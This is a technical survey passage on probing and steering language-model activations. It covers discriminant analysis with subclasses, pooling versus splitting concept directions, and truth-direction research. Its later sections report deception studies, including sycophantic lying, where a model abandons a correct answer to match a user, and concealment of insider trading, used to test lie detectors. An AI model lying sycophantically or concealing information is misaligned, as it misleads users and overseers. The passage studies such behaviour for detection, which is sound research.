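Accounts of SDA use different denominators, which changes the order of the directions. The palmprint paper uses the covariance within subclasses, while *Speed-up and multi-view extensions to Subclass Discriminant Analysis* (2019) uses the total scatter of the data. In the running example, the within-subclass covariance gives a leading direction of (1, 0), and the rare subtype has an AUC of 0.5, worse than with δ. The total scatter gives a leading direction of about (1, 0.49) and an AUC of 0.97. Keeping both directions is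 safest, because together they span the same plane with either denominator.

SDA also needs the number of subclasses. Its clustering step orders the examples of each class by a nearest-neighbour procedure and divides them into the same number of subclasses for every class. Zhu and Martínez offer two ways to choose that number. One leaves out each example in turn and counts classification errors. The other compares the leading directions of the between-class matrix with the directions in which the data as a whole vary most, and selects the number for which they overlap least. The overlap matters because SDA maximises one matrix relative to the other, and the result is unreliable when both are large along the same directions. Zhu and Martínez (2004) had already tried to make this selection fast in *Optimal Subclass Discovery for Discriminant Analysis*. In *On Optimizing Subclass Discriminant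 Analysis Using a Pre-clustering Technique*, Kim still considers it the method's main problem, because the user has to check every candidate partition.

Both criteria favour the partition that is most useful for classification. The number of subtypes in that partition needn't equal the number of real clusters, because splitting a single curved cluster in two can also improve a classifier.

### Clusters with different shapes

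MDA's shared covariance is a strong assumption. If one kind of deceptive reply varies much more than another, a shared W will be too wide for one cluster and too narrow for the other. MclustDA, which Scrucca credits to Fraley and Raftery, gives each class its own number of clusters and its own covariance structure. The log-odds then generally contain quadratic terms, as in QDA, and no longer reduce to a set of linear probes.

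To limit the number of parameters, MclustDA writes each covariance as λDADᵀ, where λ sets the cluster's volume, A its shape and D its orientation. The user can hold any of these equal across clusters or let them vary. The simplest option, round clusters of equal size, needs one number for all the covariances in a class, while the most flexible needs a full matrix for every cluster. Users usually choose the covariance option and the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a high likelihood and penalises every parameter. Because the criterion measures how well the mixture describes each class, it can support adding a cluster that improves the description of the positives even if that cluster does nothing to separate them from the negatives.

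### Regions instead of clusters

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops the Gaussians altogether. It was written in response to concept activation vectors, the weights of linear probes used to explain image classifiers. Its example is a network that separates tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network's last layer has to make the four animals linearly separable, but it doesn't have to make striped animals linearly separable from plain ones. Tigers and zebras could lie at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, in which case no hyperplane would separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

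Crabbé and van der Schaar's method requires only that nearby activations in dense areas mostly have the same concept label. It measures closeness with a kernel κ, a function that is larger for closer points. The concept density at an activation h is the average of κ between h and the positive examples minus the average of κ between h and the negative examples, and the concept's region is where this density is positive. With a Gaussian kernel, this amounts to a mixture model with one round cluster for every training example, so one chooses the kernel's width instead of the number of clusters K. In practice, they use a support vector classifier, which classifies activations similarly but keeps only some of the training examples.

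Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, with 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions classified held-out examples substantially more accurately than linear probes, especially in later layers. They attribute this to later layers having fewer dimensions, which makes points harder to separate linearly. Their choice of concepts may also contribute. The class determines whether each concept is present, as the digit determines whether an image "contains a loop", and a network separates the classes in its later layers. The positive examples of a concept shared by several digits would then form several clusters. A language model trained to predict text has no such classes, so the advantage may not be as large there.

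They also compared two scores for how strongly a class is associated with a concept. The region-based score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. The vector-based score is the share for which a small move along the concept vector raises the predicted probability of the class. The region-based score correlated more strongly with the true share of examples showing the concept, at 1.00 against 0.60 for digits, 0.99 against 0.74 for heartbeats and 0.86 against 0.52 for birds. Using the true share as the benchmark favours the region-based score, which estimates it directly, while the vector-based score measures the network's sensitivity.

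Linear probes are sometimes enough. One experiment with concept regions tested whether a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer represents the five grades that doctors use. The probes had a linear kernel, which makes each region a half-space, and they were 90 to 100% accurate.

A region also depends on the scale of the coordinates. The paper proves that explanations using a distance-based kernel don't change when the activation space is rotated or shifted, but stretching one axis can change them. MDA adjusts for stretching automatically because it estimates W from the data, so it is better suited to activations with very uneven variance, if there are enough data to estimate W.

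### Fitting too many clusters

K is usually unknown, so it helps to know what happens when it is too large. *Overspecified Mixture Discriminant Analysis* (Bolatov, Legg and colleagues, 2025) analyses a case in which each class is one round Gaussian but the user fits two clusters to it. The two classes are equally common and have means μ and −μ. The fitted clusters lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the class mean, and their weights are fixed and unequal. EM learns their separation and width.

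The best possible classifier in this setting is LDA with the true means. The paper's main result is that EM brings the two-cluster model's error to within about √(d/n) of this optimum, up to a constant, for n examples in d dimensions. LDA with estimated means has the same rate, so by this measure the extra cluster doesn't slow learning. EM draws the two clusters together until they nearly coincide, and the number of rounds it needs grows only like log(n/d). If the two weights are equal, an earlier result gives the same error rate, but the number of rounds grows roughly like √(n/d).

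The theorem applies only when each fitted cluster starts within about 0.7 standard deviations of the class mean, so it doesn't cover EM started from randomly chosen examples, which in many dimensions lie much further out. It allows only one extra cluster and a round covariance, and it doesn't address fitting more clusters than subtypes to a class that has subtypes. The rate is also uninformative for many activation datasets. With 4,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, √(d/n) is 1, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

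The paper's experiments go beyond these assumptions. On remote-sensing measurements of six types of vegetation, MDA with two clusters per class had an accuracy of 0.998, versus 0.990 for LDA. It corrected 13 of LDA's mistakes and made no new ones. On satellite photographs, MDA with two or five clusters per class did about as well as LDA when each class formed one group, and better when a class formed several. These results suggest that using moderately too many clusters is often harmless, but the datasets have far fewer effective dimensions than a language model's activations.

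It may even help to start with more clusters than there are subtypes. Bolatov and colleagues cite advice from Dasgupta and Schulman to begin with about log(K)/π_min clusters, where K is the number of subtypes and π_min is the smallest share. For two subtypes with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this is about seven. If EM starts from only two random examples, both will probably come from the common subtype, while seven have a fair chance of including the rare one.

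### Why activations need fewer dimensions first

As with LDA, the covariance matrices are hard to estimate. MDA has only one, but a mixture with a full covariance for each of three clusters needs about 24 million numbers in 4,000 dimensions. A cluster with its own full covariance can also shrink onto a few examples, which makes its density there, and therefore the likelihood, grow without limit. EM may then return a fit that has a very high likelihood but describes only those examples.

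EM has trouble finding the clusters in high dimensions, even when the covariance is known and spherical. Suppose two subtypes have orthogonal means of length 6, with unit-variance noise in each coordinate, and EM starts from one random example of each. The first expectation step in effect projects every activation onto the line through the two examples. Along that line, the subtype means are typically 8.3 standard deviations apart in two dimensions, 5.5 in 50, and only 0.8 in 4,000, where the line's direction is mostly determined by noise in the two examples. Even in 4,000 dimensions, almost all the responsibilities are close to 0 or 1, because differences summed over thousands of coordinates make the log-odds very large. EM therefore starts with a poor and nearly all-or-nothing division of the activations, which later steps may never correct.

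Reducing the activations to a few dozen dimensions avoids both problems, provided that the reduction preserves the subtypes. This is usually done with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Bolatov and colleagues used it to reduce the vegetation data from 204 dimensions to 30 before fitting MDA. But PCA can easily discard a rare subtype. In the running example with balanced classes, the rare subtype raises the variance along its own axis from 1 to 2.7 when it makes up 10% of the positives, but only to 1.2 when it makes up 1%. If a few dozen unrelated directions have more variance than the subtype's axis, PCA keeps those directions and drops the subtype before the mixture model is fitted.

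Other reductions use the class labels. Keeping only the Fisher direction would remove the differences between subtypes that the mixture is supposed to model. *Bags of Projected Nearest Neighbours* (2025) describes a less drastic reduction that doesn't require specifying the number of subtypes. It builds one covariance matrix from the differences between each example and its near neighbours in the same class, and another from the differences to near neighbours in other classes. It then keeps the directions in which the second is largest relative to the first. The paper compares the first matrix to the within-cluster covariance of an MDA model with a very large number of clusters. *High-Dimensional Discriminant Analysis* (Bouveyron, Girard and Schmid, 2007) instead builds the reduction into the mixture by assuming that each group of data lies close to its own low-dimensional subspace.

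## Deciding whether to pool or split a class

Estimating a separate direction for each subtype avoids the bias of pooling but leaves fewer examples for each estimate. With unlimited data, separate directions are at least as accurate as a pooled one. With a few dozen examples, the pooled direction can be closer to every subtype's true direction than that subtype's own estimate, because averaging more examples removes more noise.

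### When a biased average is more accurate

Suppose the positive class has four subtypes with eight examples each, and the researcher knows the mean of the negatives exactly. The noise has variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but often most of their variance lies in far fewer, and the calculation depends only on the total variance.

Each of the four subtypes has a direction d_k = s + e_k, where s is shared and has length 5. Each e_k has length 2 and is orthogonal to s and to the other e_k. An average of n examples contains noise with an expected squared length of 100/n.

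- **Split:** the true direction has squared length 25 + 4 = 29, and eight examples leave noise of 100/8 = 12.5. The cosine similarity between the estimate and d_k is about √(29/41.5) = 0.84.
- **Pooled:** δ is s plus a quarter of the sum of the e_k. Its squared length is 26, and so is its inner product with each d_k. All 32 examples together leave noise of 100/32 ≈ 3.1, so the cosine similarity with each d_k is about 26/√(29.1 × 29) = 0.89.

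Pooling is therefore better for all four subtypes. If the subtypes' directions are orthogonal and each has length 6, splitting gives a cosine similarity of √(36/48.5) = 0.86 and pooling gives 9/√(12.1 × 36) = 0.43. The table shows how the cosine similarities change with the number of examples.

| Examples per subtype | Shared part: pooled | Shared part: split | Nothing shared: pooled | Nothing shared: split |
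|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The same calculation gives a general rule. Let there be K subtypes with n examples each, directions of length L, a cosine similarity of ρ between any two directions, and a total noise variance of D. The squared length of δ is then qL², where

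q = (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

The squared cosine similarities with a subtype's true direction are approximately

pooled: q²L² / (qL² + D/(Kn))
split: L² / (L² + D/n).

Comparing the two shows that pooling is more accurate when

n < D(q² − 1/K) / (L²q(1 − q)).

In the example with a shared part, the right-hand side is 20.6, so pooling is better with up to 20 examples per subtype. Splitting is better at every sample size when ρ is at most 1/(1 + √K), because the right-hand side is then zero or negative. That limit is 1/3 for four subtypes and 1/5 for sixteen. So a small dataset justifies pooling only if the subtypes have a fair amount in common, as the various kinds of refusal may.

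Wrongly pooling a class can hurt detection much more than unnecessarily splitting it. With eight examples per subtype and a 1% false-alarm rate, a pooled detector and a split detector, which takes the largest of four scores, both catch about 99% of positives when the subtypes have a shared part. When they share nothing, the split detector still catches 99%, but the pooled detector catches only 60%.

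A third option is to start from the pooled estimate and move part of the way toward each subtype's own estimate. In the example with a shared part, moving 27% of the way works best and gives a cosine similarity of 0.91, higher than either pooling or splitting. With nothing shared, it is best to move all the way, which is the same as splitting.

### Agreement among individual examples

The rule requires L, D and ρ, which nobody knows in advance. If each positive example has a matched negative, the differences within pairs contain some information about them.

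In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed activation differences for the 36 behaviours of Llama-2-7B-Chat that Braun later studied. They ran each multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour appended and once with the answer that doesn't, and took the difference between the two activations. The steering vector was the mean of 250 such differences. Adding it shifted the model toward the intended answers on average, but shifted it away from them on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets.

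The same two measurements predicted reliable steering: the separation of the classes along δ, and agreement, which is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean. Braun's later work uses the same model and datasets, so it extends these results but doesn't independently confirm them. It divides the average length of the individual differences by the length of their mean. This ratio was near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable. If all differences had equal length, the average cosine similarity between two differences would be about 0.25 for the most steerable behaviours and below about 0.06 for the least steerable.

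Noise and subtypes both lower the agreement between positives, so low agreement alone isn't evidence of subtypes. In the 100-dimensional example, if all positives belonged to one subtype of length 6, the average cosine similarity between two positives, measured from the negative mean, would be about 0.26. With four orthogonal subtypes, it would be about 0.07. A researcher who sees only the overall average can't tell whether to collect more data or split the class.

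Braun also finds that the lengths of the differences have a single bell-shaped peak for every behaviour, and concludes that complex multimodal distributions don't cause unreliable steering. That conclusion holds only for lengths, because orthogonal subtypes with directions of equal length would also produce a single peak.

High agreement can also be misleading. When the training prompts included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, ten pairs were enough for most datasets to give a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from 500 pairs. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. The differences probably agreed partly because every pair in a dataset contained the same two instructions, worded the same way.

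Without instructions, most datasets needed about 100 pairs to reach 0.9 and 150 to reach 0.95. Splitting 100 pairs equally among four subtypes leaves 25 for each. If the disagreement is all noise, a behaviour that only just reaches 0.9 with 100 pairs would reach about 0.72 with 25.

### Alignment and granularity

Robertson and colleagues, whose 500 difference vectors per concept come from 5 prompt pairs on each of 100 questions, summarise the disagreement between questions in a single number. They call the average cosine similarity over all pairs of vectors the alignment, A. Let γ be the average over only those pairs that share a question. Granularity is the ratio

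G = γ / A,

averaged over layers. If the concept's direction depends on the question, vectors from the same question agree more than vectors in general, and G rises above 1.

Independent noise reduces γ and A by the same factor, so it cancels in their ratio. This makes granularity more informative than agreement. If the prompts have no effect of their own, G is about 1/q, with q as in the rule above. G is 1.12 in the example with a shared part and 4 in the example without one.

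Robertson and colleagues report values of granularity, G, from 0.73 to 1.30 across three models. Two orthogonal groups of questions would give a G of about 2, so most of these concepts seem to have a large part in common across questions. But the prompts also affect G, because two vectors from the same question always come from different prompt pairs, while a fifth of the comparisons between questions use the same prompt pair. Suppose sharing a prompt pair raises the similarity by b and sharing a question raises it by c. Then G is above 1 only if c is greater than about b/5, so inconsistent prompts can hide variation between questions. This explains how half of the concepts on Gemma 3 27B can have a G below 1. Hallucination has the lowest G on that model, and two of its five prompt pairs pointed in different directions from the rest.

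The correlation of −0.46 mentioned earlier is between granularity and the best steering scores. The abstract reports it as a Pearson correlation, which measures a linear relationship, and the body as a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. The tabulated results give −0.46 for both. For granularity's correlation with the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score, the abstract reports a Pearson value of 0.44 and the body a Spearman value of 0.37.

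The body of the paper presents these correlations as results for single models, but the p-values are consistent only with the pooled set of 60 model-concept pairs. Within each model, the tabulated scores give Pearson correlations with granularity of −0.17 for Gemma 3 27B, −0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.52 for Gemma 2 2B. With 20 concepts per model, −0.17 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the pooled correlation comes from differences between models, since Gemma 3 27B has both the lowest average granularity and the highest average score.

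### The case for searching before splitting

Robertson and colleagues argue that a useful single direction usually exists but is hard to find, partly because the best settings vary so much. Many earlier studies used the same layer for every concept. But the best layer differs a lot between concepts, and some concepts work only in a narrow range of strengths, so a fixed setting can make a good vector look bad.

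To test this, they searched over all layers and nine steering strengths, with 50 trials per search. The score was the average of two grades out of 100, for how strongly a reply expressed the concept and how coherent it was. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest alignment cut the average number of trials needed from 13.7 to 8.2 and changed the best score by only 0.16 points on average. Researchers can therefore use alignment to choose which layers to steer, even if they can't use it to decide whether to split a class.

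The best steering scores support the thesis, at least for the larger Gemma model. On Gemma 3 27B they averaged 87.2, compared with 86.0 for prompting the model with the five positive prompts, and steering beat the average prompt on 10 of the 20 concepts. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because the search chose the layer and strength using the same questions as the final score.

The thesis is less convincing for the lowest scores. A fluent reply with no trace of the concept can score about 50, so the best score for "evil" on Gemma 2 2B, 55.3, suggests that steering barely worked. The concept may need several directions, but a small model may also have trouble expressing it fluently under any intervention.

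Even a perfect search can't remove real variation between questions. In an analysis of variance, Robertson and colleagues attributed 42% of the variation among the difference vectors to the question, 16% to the prompt pair and 42% to the combination of the two. If the vectors were pure noise, the question would still account for about 20% of the variation, because there are 100 questions and only 500 vectors. If all of the variation attributed to the combination is noise, the question's real share is about 31%. Concepts that depended strongly on the question in one model tended to do so in the others, which also suggests that much of the effect is real.

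Changing the weights in the average didn't help. On eight concepts, giving less weight to inconsistent prompts raised the score by 0.1, and dropping the worst prompt lowered it by 0.7. A third vector, which followed the largest variation between questions, lowered the score by 18.8. This was predictable, because that method subtracts the part that the questions share before it looks for a direction. Robertson and colleagues conclude that no single vector can remove the question effect. This is certain geometrically, because one vector can't point in several directions. How much it matters for steering depends on the size of the shared part, which is usually large by their own granularity figures.

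Directions can also vary between questions without falling into a few subtypes. For example, a direction that rotates gradually with question difficulty would raise granularity. Checking for subtypes requires looking at the distribution itself.

### Clusters that aren't there

K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, so running it doesn't settle whether to split a class. When run with two clusters on a single bell curve with variance 1, it cuts the curve at the mean and places the centres at −0.8 and 0.8. The centres look even further apart in many dimensions. Splitting 32 examples of pure noise in 100 dimensions into two random halves typically gives means 3.5 standard deviations apart.

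Current steering methods often choose the number of clusters by how well the resulting directions steer. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran k-means on the activations of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. It tried two to six clusters and kept the number that steered best. This is a reasonable way to tune a steering method, but better steering is weak evidence that the clusters are real, because splitting a single elongated cloud also gives several directions, some of which may steer better than the average.

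Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. This score is the average over all examples of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is an example's average distance to the rest of its cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. This version did worse on all six models, by an average of 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also allowed different numbers of positive and negative clusters, so the silhouette score may not be the cause.

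A silhouette score is hard to interpret on its own. The single bell curve, cut in two, scores about 0.55. The four orthogonal subtypes in 100 dimensions score only about 0.14, even with every example in its correct group, because the noise adds so much to every distance. The score also requires at least two clusters, so it can't be used to compare splitting a class with leaving it whole.

**A single-Gaussian null** shows how well data from a single Gaussian would cluster by chance. One fits a Gaussian to the positive class, draws many artificial datasets of the same size from it, and runs the whole clustering procedure on each, including any dimensionality reduction. If the real data don't cluster clearly better than the artificial data, there is no reason to believe in the clusters. If the real data score higher than all of 99 artificial datasets, the p-value is 0.01.

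**Held-out likelihood** tests whether one cluster or several better predict new data. The test fits a single Gaussian and a mixture to some of the examples, then calculates the average log-density each model assigns to the rest. Extra clusters always improve the fit to the training data, but they improve predictions only if they describe patterns that also occur in the held-out examples.

The table applies both ideas to one coordinate, where each cloud has variance 1 and the dataset is very large.

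| Data | Variance left after k-means makes two clusters | Gain in log-density per example from a second cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud | 36% | none |
| Two clouds, centres 2 apart | 32% | 0.01 |
| Two clouds, centres 6 apart | 10% | 0.46 |

Both tests easily detect the clouds that are 6 apart. Detecting a gain of 0.01 per example would require a great many examples, so with typical datasets the tests will miss subtypes that overlap this much. Both tests can also give false positives, because two Gaussians may fit a single curved, skewed or heavy-tailed cloud better than one Gaussian does.

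**Stability under resampling** checks whether clustering finds the same groups in different samples of the data. The procedure is to cluster two random halves separately, use each result to assign a third set of examples to groups, and measure how often the two assignments agree, corrected for chance. Poor agreement is a good reason not to split, but good agreement is weaker evidence for splitting, since k-means cuts a single long cloud across the middle every time.

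A simpler check is to plot the distribution of the examples' angles from their average direction. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) plot the share of a concept's examples that fall within each angle. For images containing stripes, at layer 12 of the vision model CLIP ViT-B/32, the curve rose steeply, levelled off and rose steeply again, which they interpret as two clusters. The check works only when the clusters lie at different angles from the average. Equal orthogonal subtypes all lie at the same angle, so their curve has a single rise.

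### Topic or concept

Real clusters can be unrelated to the concept. For example, the clusters of harmful prompts that Abdullaev and colleagues found may reflect topic. The researchers labelled each cluster by hand after looking at its most frequent words, so the labels can't be used to test whether the clusters reflect different kinds of harm.

Topic clusters can even look like opposed subtypes. Suppose the honest examples on two topics are centred at (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and deception adds (0, 3) to the activations in both. The deceptive examples form two clear clusters, at (4, 3) and (−4, 3), and would pass all of the tests above. The directions from the overall honest mean to these clusters have a cosine similarity of −0.28. But the direction from each topic's own honest mean is (0, 3) in both cases, so splitting would halve the data for each estimate without revealing a different direction.

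Researchers can decide whether to pool or split a class by clustering the positives and comparing each cluster with negatives from the same context. If the resulting differences are similar, the class needs only one direction, however many clusters it has. Researchers can also assign the negatives to the positives' clusters. If the negatives are spread across those clusters in similar proportions to the positives, the clusters probably reflect the context. Neither check is conclusive, since Xenos and colleagues warn that hidden imbalances can remain even after researchers balance the obvious factors.

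Discarding a real cluster can also be a mistake. Robertson and colleagues averaged only the largest group of prompt pairs whose directions had pairwise cosine similarities above 0.7. For hallucination, this raised the best score on Gemma 2 2B by 3.19 points. On Gemma 3 27B, it lowered scores by 1.34 points at matched layers and strengths, apparently because the excluded prompts contained useful variety.

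### Scoring each subtype separately

The most direct evidence for splitting a class is that a pooled direction fails on a particular subtype. Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification when the subtypes are unlabelled, as with the collapsed-lung detector described earlier. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest looking for such failures by labelling the subclasses of a test set in advance, searching the classifier's errors for a pattern, or clustering the examples automatically.

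Evaluating a probe by subtype means reporting the AUC and detection rate for each subtype, with the same negatives and the same threshold throughout. Separate thresholds would hide poor detection of some subtypes, and a deployed detector couldn't use them because the subtype of each input is unknown. For steering, it means grading the effect separately on each kind of prompt.

These scores are imprecise for small subtypes. With ten positives and many negatives, an AUC of 0.68 has a standard error of about 0.09. A detector that catches all ten positives could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at the 95% confidence level. Collecting more examples of a rare subtype may therefore help more than using a better estimator, because the extra examples improve both the direction and the test.

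When there are no subclass labels, clusters can replace them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni et al.) clusters a trained network's features within each class, then trains a second classifier to do well on the worst cluster. This can help even if the clusters don't match any human category, but they need to separate the examples on which the first classifier fails from the rest.

Clusters are less suitable for judging whether a split was worthwhile. Suppose the positives form a single round cloud centred 3 standard deviations from the negatives, and we cut it in half along the line from the negatives through its centre. The means of the two halves lie 3.1 standard deviations from the negatives in slightly different directions, so each half appears to benefit from its own direction. The same effect appears on held-out data, because the same cut produces the same halves. But the pooled detector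 catches 75% of the positives at a 1% false-alarm rate, and no other detector can do better on these two clouds. A fair comparison therefore requires running the complete pooled and split detectors on new data at the same overall false-alarm rate, and scoring them on subtypes that someone defined without looking at the activations.

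## Truth and deception: one direction or several

Negation is the easiest way to test whether a concept needs more than one direction, because grammar defines the subtypes before anyone looks at the activations. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia" are both true, and researchers can generate thousands of such statements with undisputed labels. Deception is much harder to test because people disagree about which examples belong in the class.

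### Affirmative and negated statements

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, used facts in four forms: affirmative or negated, and true or false. This 2×2 design gives a mean difference for each grammatical form:

t_A = mean of true affirmatives − mean of false affirmatives
t_N = mean of true negations − mean of false negations.

Half the sum of these vectors is the part they share, and half their difference is the part that changes sign with negation:

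t_G = ½(t_A + t_N) and t_P = ½(t_A − t_N).

The general truth direction is t_G and the polarity direction is t_P, so t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P.

A probe along t_A scores true negations above false ones by t_A·t_N on average. If t_A and t_N are equally long, this equals |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the probe scores false negations above true ones on average whenever the polarity part t_P is longer than the shared part t_G. Suppose t_G = (2, 0), t_P = (0, 3) and the noise has variance 1 in every direction. Then t_A = (2, 3), t_N = (2, −3), and the probe has an AUC of 0.995 on affirmatives and 0.16 on negations.

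A feature that represents whether the city and country match would behave like t_P. They match in true affirmations and in false negations ("Paris is not in France"), so the feature correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

Balanced pooling removes t_P from δ. If both classes are half affirmative and half negated, δ = ½t_A + ½t_N = t_G, and the AUC in the example is 0.92 on both forms. Adding only a few negations isn't enough, because when affirmatives make up a share a of each class, δ = t_G + (2a − 1)t_P. With 90% affirmatives, the AUC on negations is only 0.23, and it rises above 0.5 only when the share of affirmatives falls below 72%.

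In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) repeated the 2×2 design on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and got results close to those in this example. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while t_G had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine similarity of t_A and t_N was −0.415, so if those two vectors are equally long, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

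Balanced data help only if the estimator uses the information about which statement in each pair is true. Vicidomini also computed the direction along which the differences between true and false statements are largest, ignoring their signs. With both grammatical forms in the data, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In the example above, it would also be closer to t_P, because the average squared difference is 9 along t_P and 4 along t_G. The mean difference avoids this problem because the differences along t_P have opposite signs in the two grammatical forms and cancel.

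The number of directions needed depends on the layer as well as the data. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layers 4 to 10, the probes ranked false negations above true ones almost every time. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers t_G dominated, and probes trained only on affirmative statements also worked on negations. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional account describes a stage in the computation, so reading a later layer can make a second direction unnecessary.

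The results also depend on the model. Marks and Tegmark found opposed "larger" and "smaller" directions in a 13B model, but a single direction in a 70B model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues more generally that transfer from affirmatives to negations depends more on the model than on the type of probe. However, it counts any AUC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar for a detector.

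Other differences between statements persist in later layers. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Its AUC on lists of five cities was 0.57, while a probe trained on such lists reached 0.82. Under the same conditions, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUC of 0.96 on simple facts about cities. Transfer was therefore better from sums to city facts than from lists of two to lists of five, although a human would probably group the two counting tasks together and put arithmetic elsewhere. This may be because the model can check a list of two by looking up two facts but has to keep count for a list of five.

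The number of directions needed to represent truth can appear to change with punctuation. Vicidomini compared a single direction with a full linear probe in six models. When the statements ended in a full stop, the probe's AUC was higher by 0.094 on average. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself and the gap shrank to 0.016, but this apparently one-dimensional signal was largely the identity of the answer word.

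### True, false and neither

All of these probes place true and false at opposite ends of a line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added statements that no model could have learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." In 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, they trained one probe each to separate true, false and invented statements from the rest.

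The "true" and "false" directions weren't opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, where 1 means two directions lie on the same line and 2 means they are perpendicular. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad infer that models represent truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third signal for "neither".

The third signal could produce the apparent asymmetry on its own. Suppose true statements have their mean at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, √3). The true and false means are mirror images, but subtracting the average of the other two groups gives a "true" direction of (1.5, −0.87) and a "false" direction of (−1.5, −0.87). Both point away from the invented statements, so their cosine similarity is −0.5 rather than −1. By the usual definition, their effective rank is 1.93, the same as the reported average. One direction might therefore still be enough to tell true statements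 from false ones, though recognising statements about which the model knows nothing would take a second.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also steered with four kinds of direction and measured how much more each changed the probability of the correct answer than that of a random word. On their standardised scale, the mean difference δ had the weakest effect, 0.155, compared with 0.439 for their own probe and 0.411 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, which models truth and polarity separately. This is a rare case in which δ steers clearly worse than a trained probe. Polarity imbalance can't explain it, because the true and false classes contained nearly equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

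### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues looked for differences in meaning instead of grammar. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, by logic, as facts about the world, within a work of fiction, or as descriptions of ethical behaviour. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again after a user claimed relevant expertise and proposed an answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. For the "expectation-inverted" dataset, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the user's expectation.

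Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUCs of about 0.55 on these lies. The result is less surprising for the inverted set, where tracking literal truth lowers a probe's AUC. On that set, a perfect detector of literal falsehood would have an AUC of 0, and a perfect detector of violated expectations would have an AUC of 1. A probe that picked up some of both could have an AUC near 0.5.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that the same model contains general directions, directions shared by some domains, and narrow ones.

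The joint probe is weaker evidence of a shared representation than it may seem. If the K domains have linearly independent directions d_k, there is always a w with w·d_k = 1 for every k, because w has thousands of coordinates and must meet only K conditions. Even if the directions are all perpendicular and the domains share nothing, positives still score higher than negatives along the sum of the directions in every domain. Only noise limits how well such a probe works. Good transfer to a domain left out of training is better evidence, and Ying and colleagues found such transfer among the five kinds of truth but not for the two kinds of lie.

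Ying and colleagues tried to separate general from specific directions by training a probe on all domains, projecting its direction out of the activations, and repeating the process with a new probe. The first direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logical statements and 1.00 on a test about concealing insider trading. After removing the general directions, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were accurate on their own domains and near chance on others, so the activations do contain domain-specific information. The general directions could still be combinations of specific ones, a possibility they raise themselves.

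The covariance-weighted cosine similarity described earlier explains which transfers fail. When it uses the overall covariance of the test set, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose the data have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores correlate at 0.83 because the axis on which they disagree has little effect on the scores. In Ying and colleagues' data, the activations had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

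The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of training and test domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Part of this close fit is expected, because the probe trained on the test domain separated its classes almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores agreed with it had to do well too. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the test domain, so it can explain a failed transfer but can't be used to predict one in an unlabelled domain. Still, the result shows that low ordinary cosine similarity is poor evidence of separate concepts. For instance, Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model whether a statement is correct made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question, but that alone doesn't show that the two directions rank statements differently.

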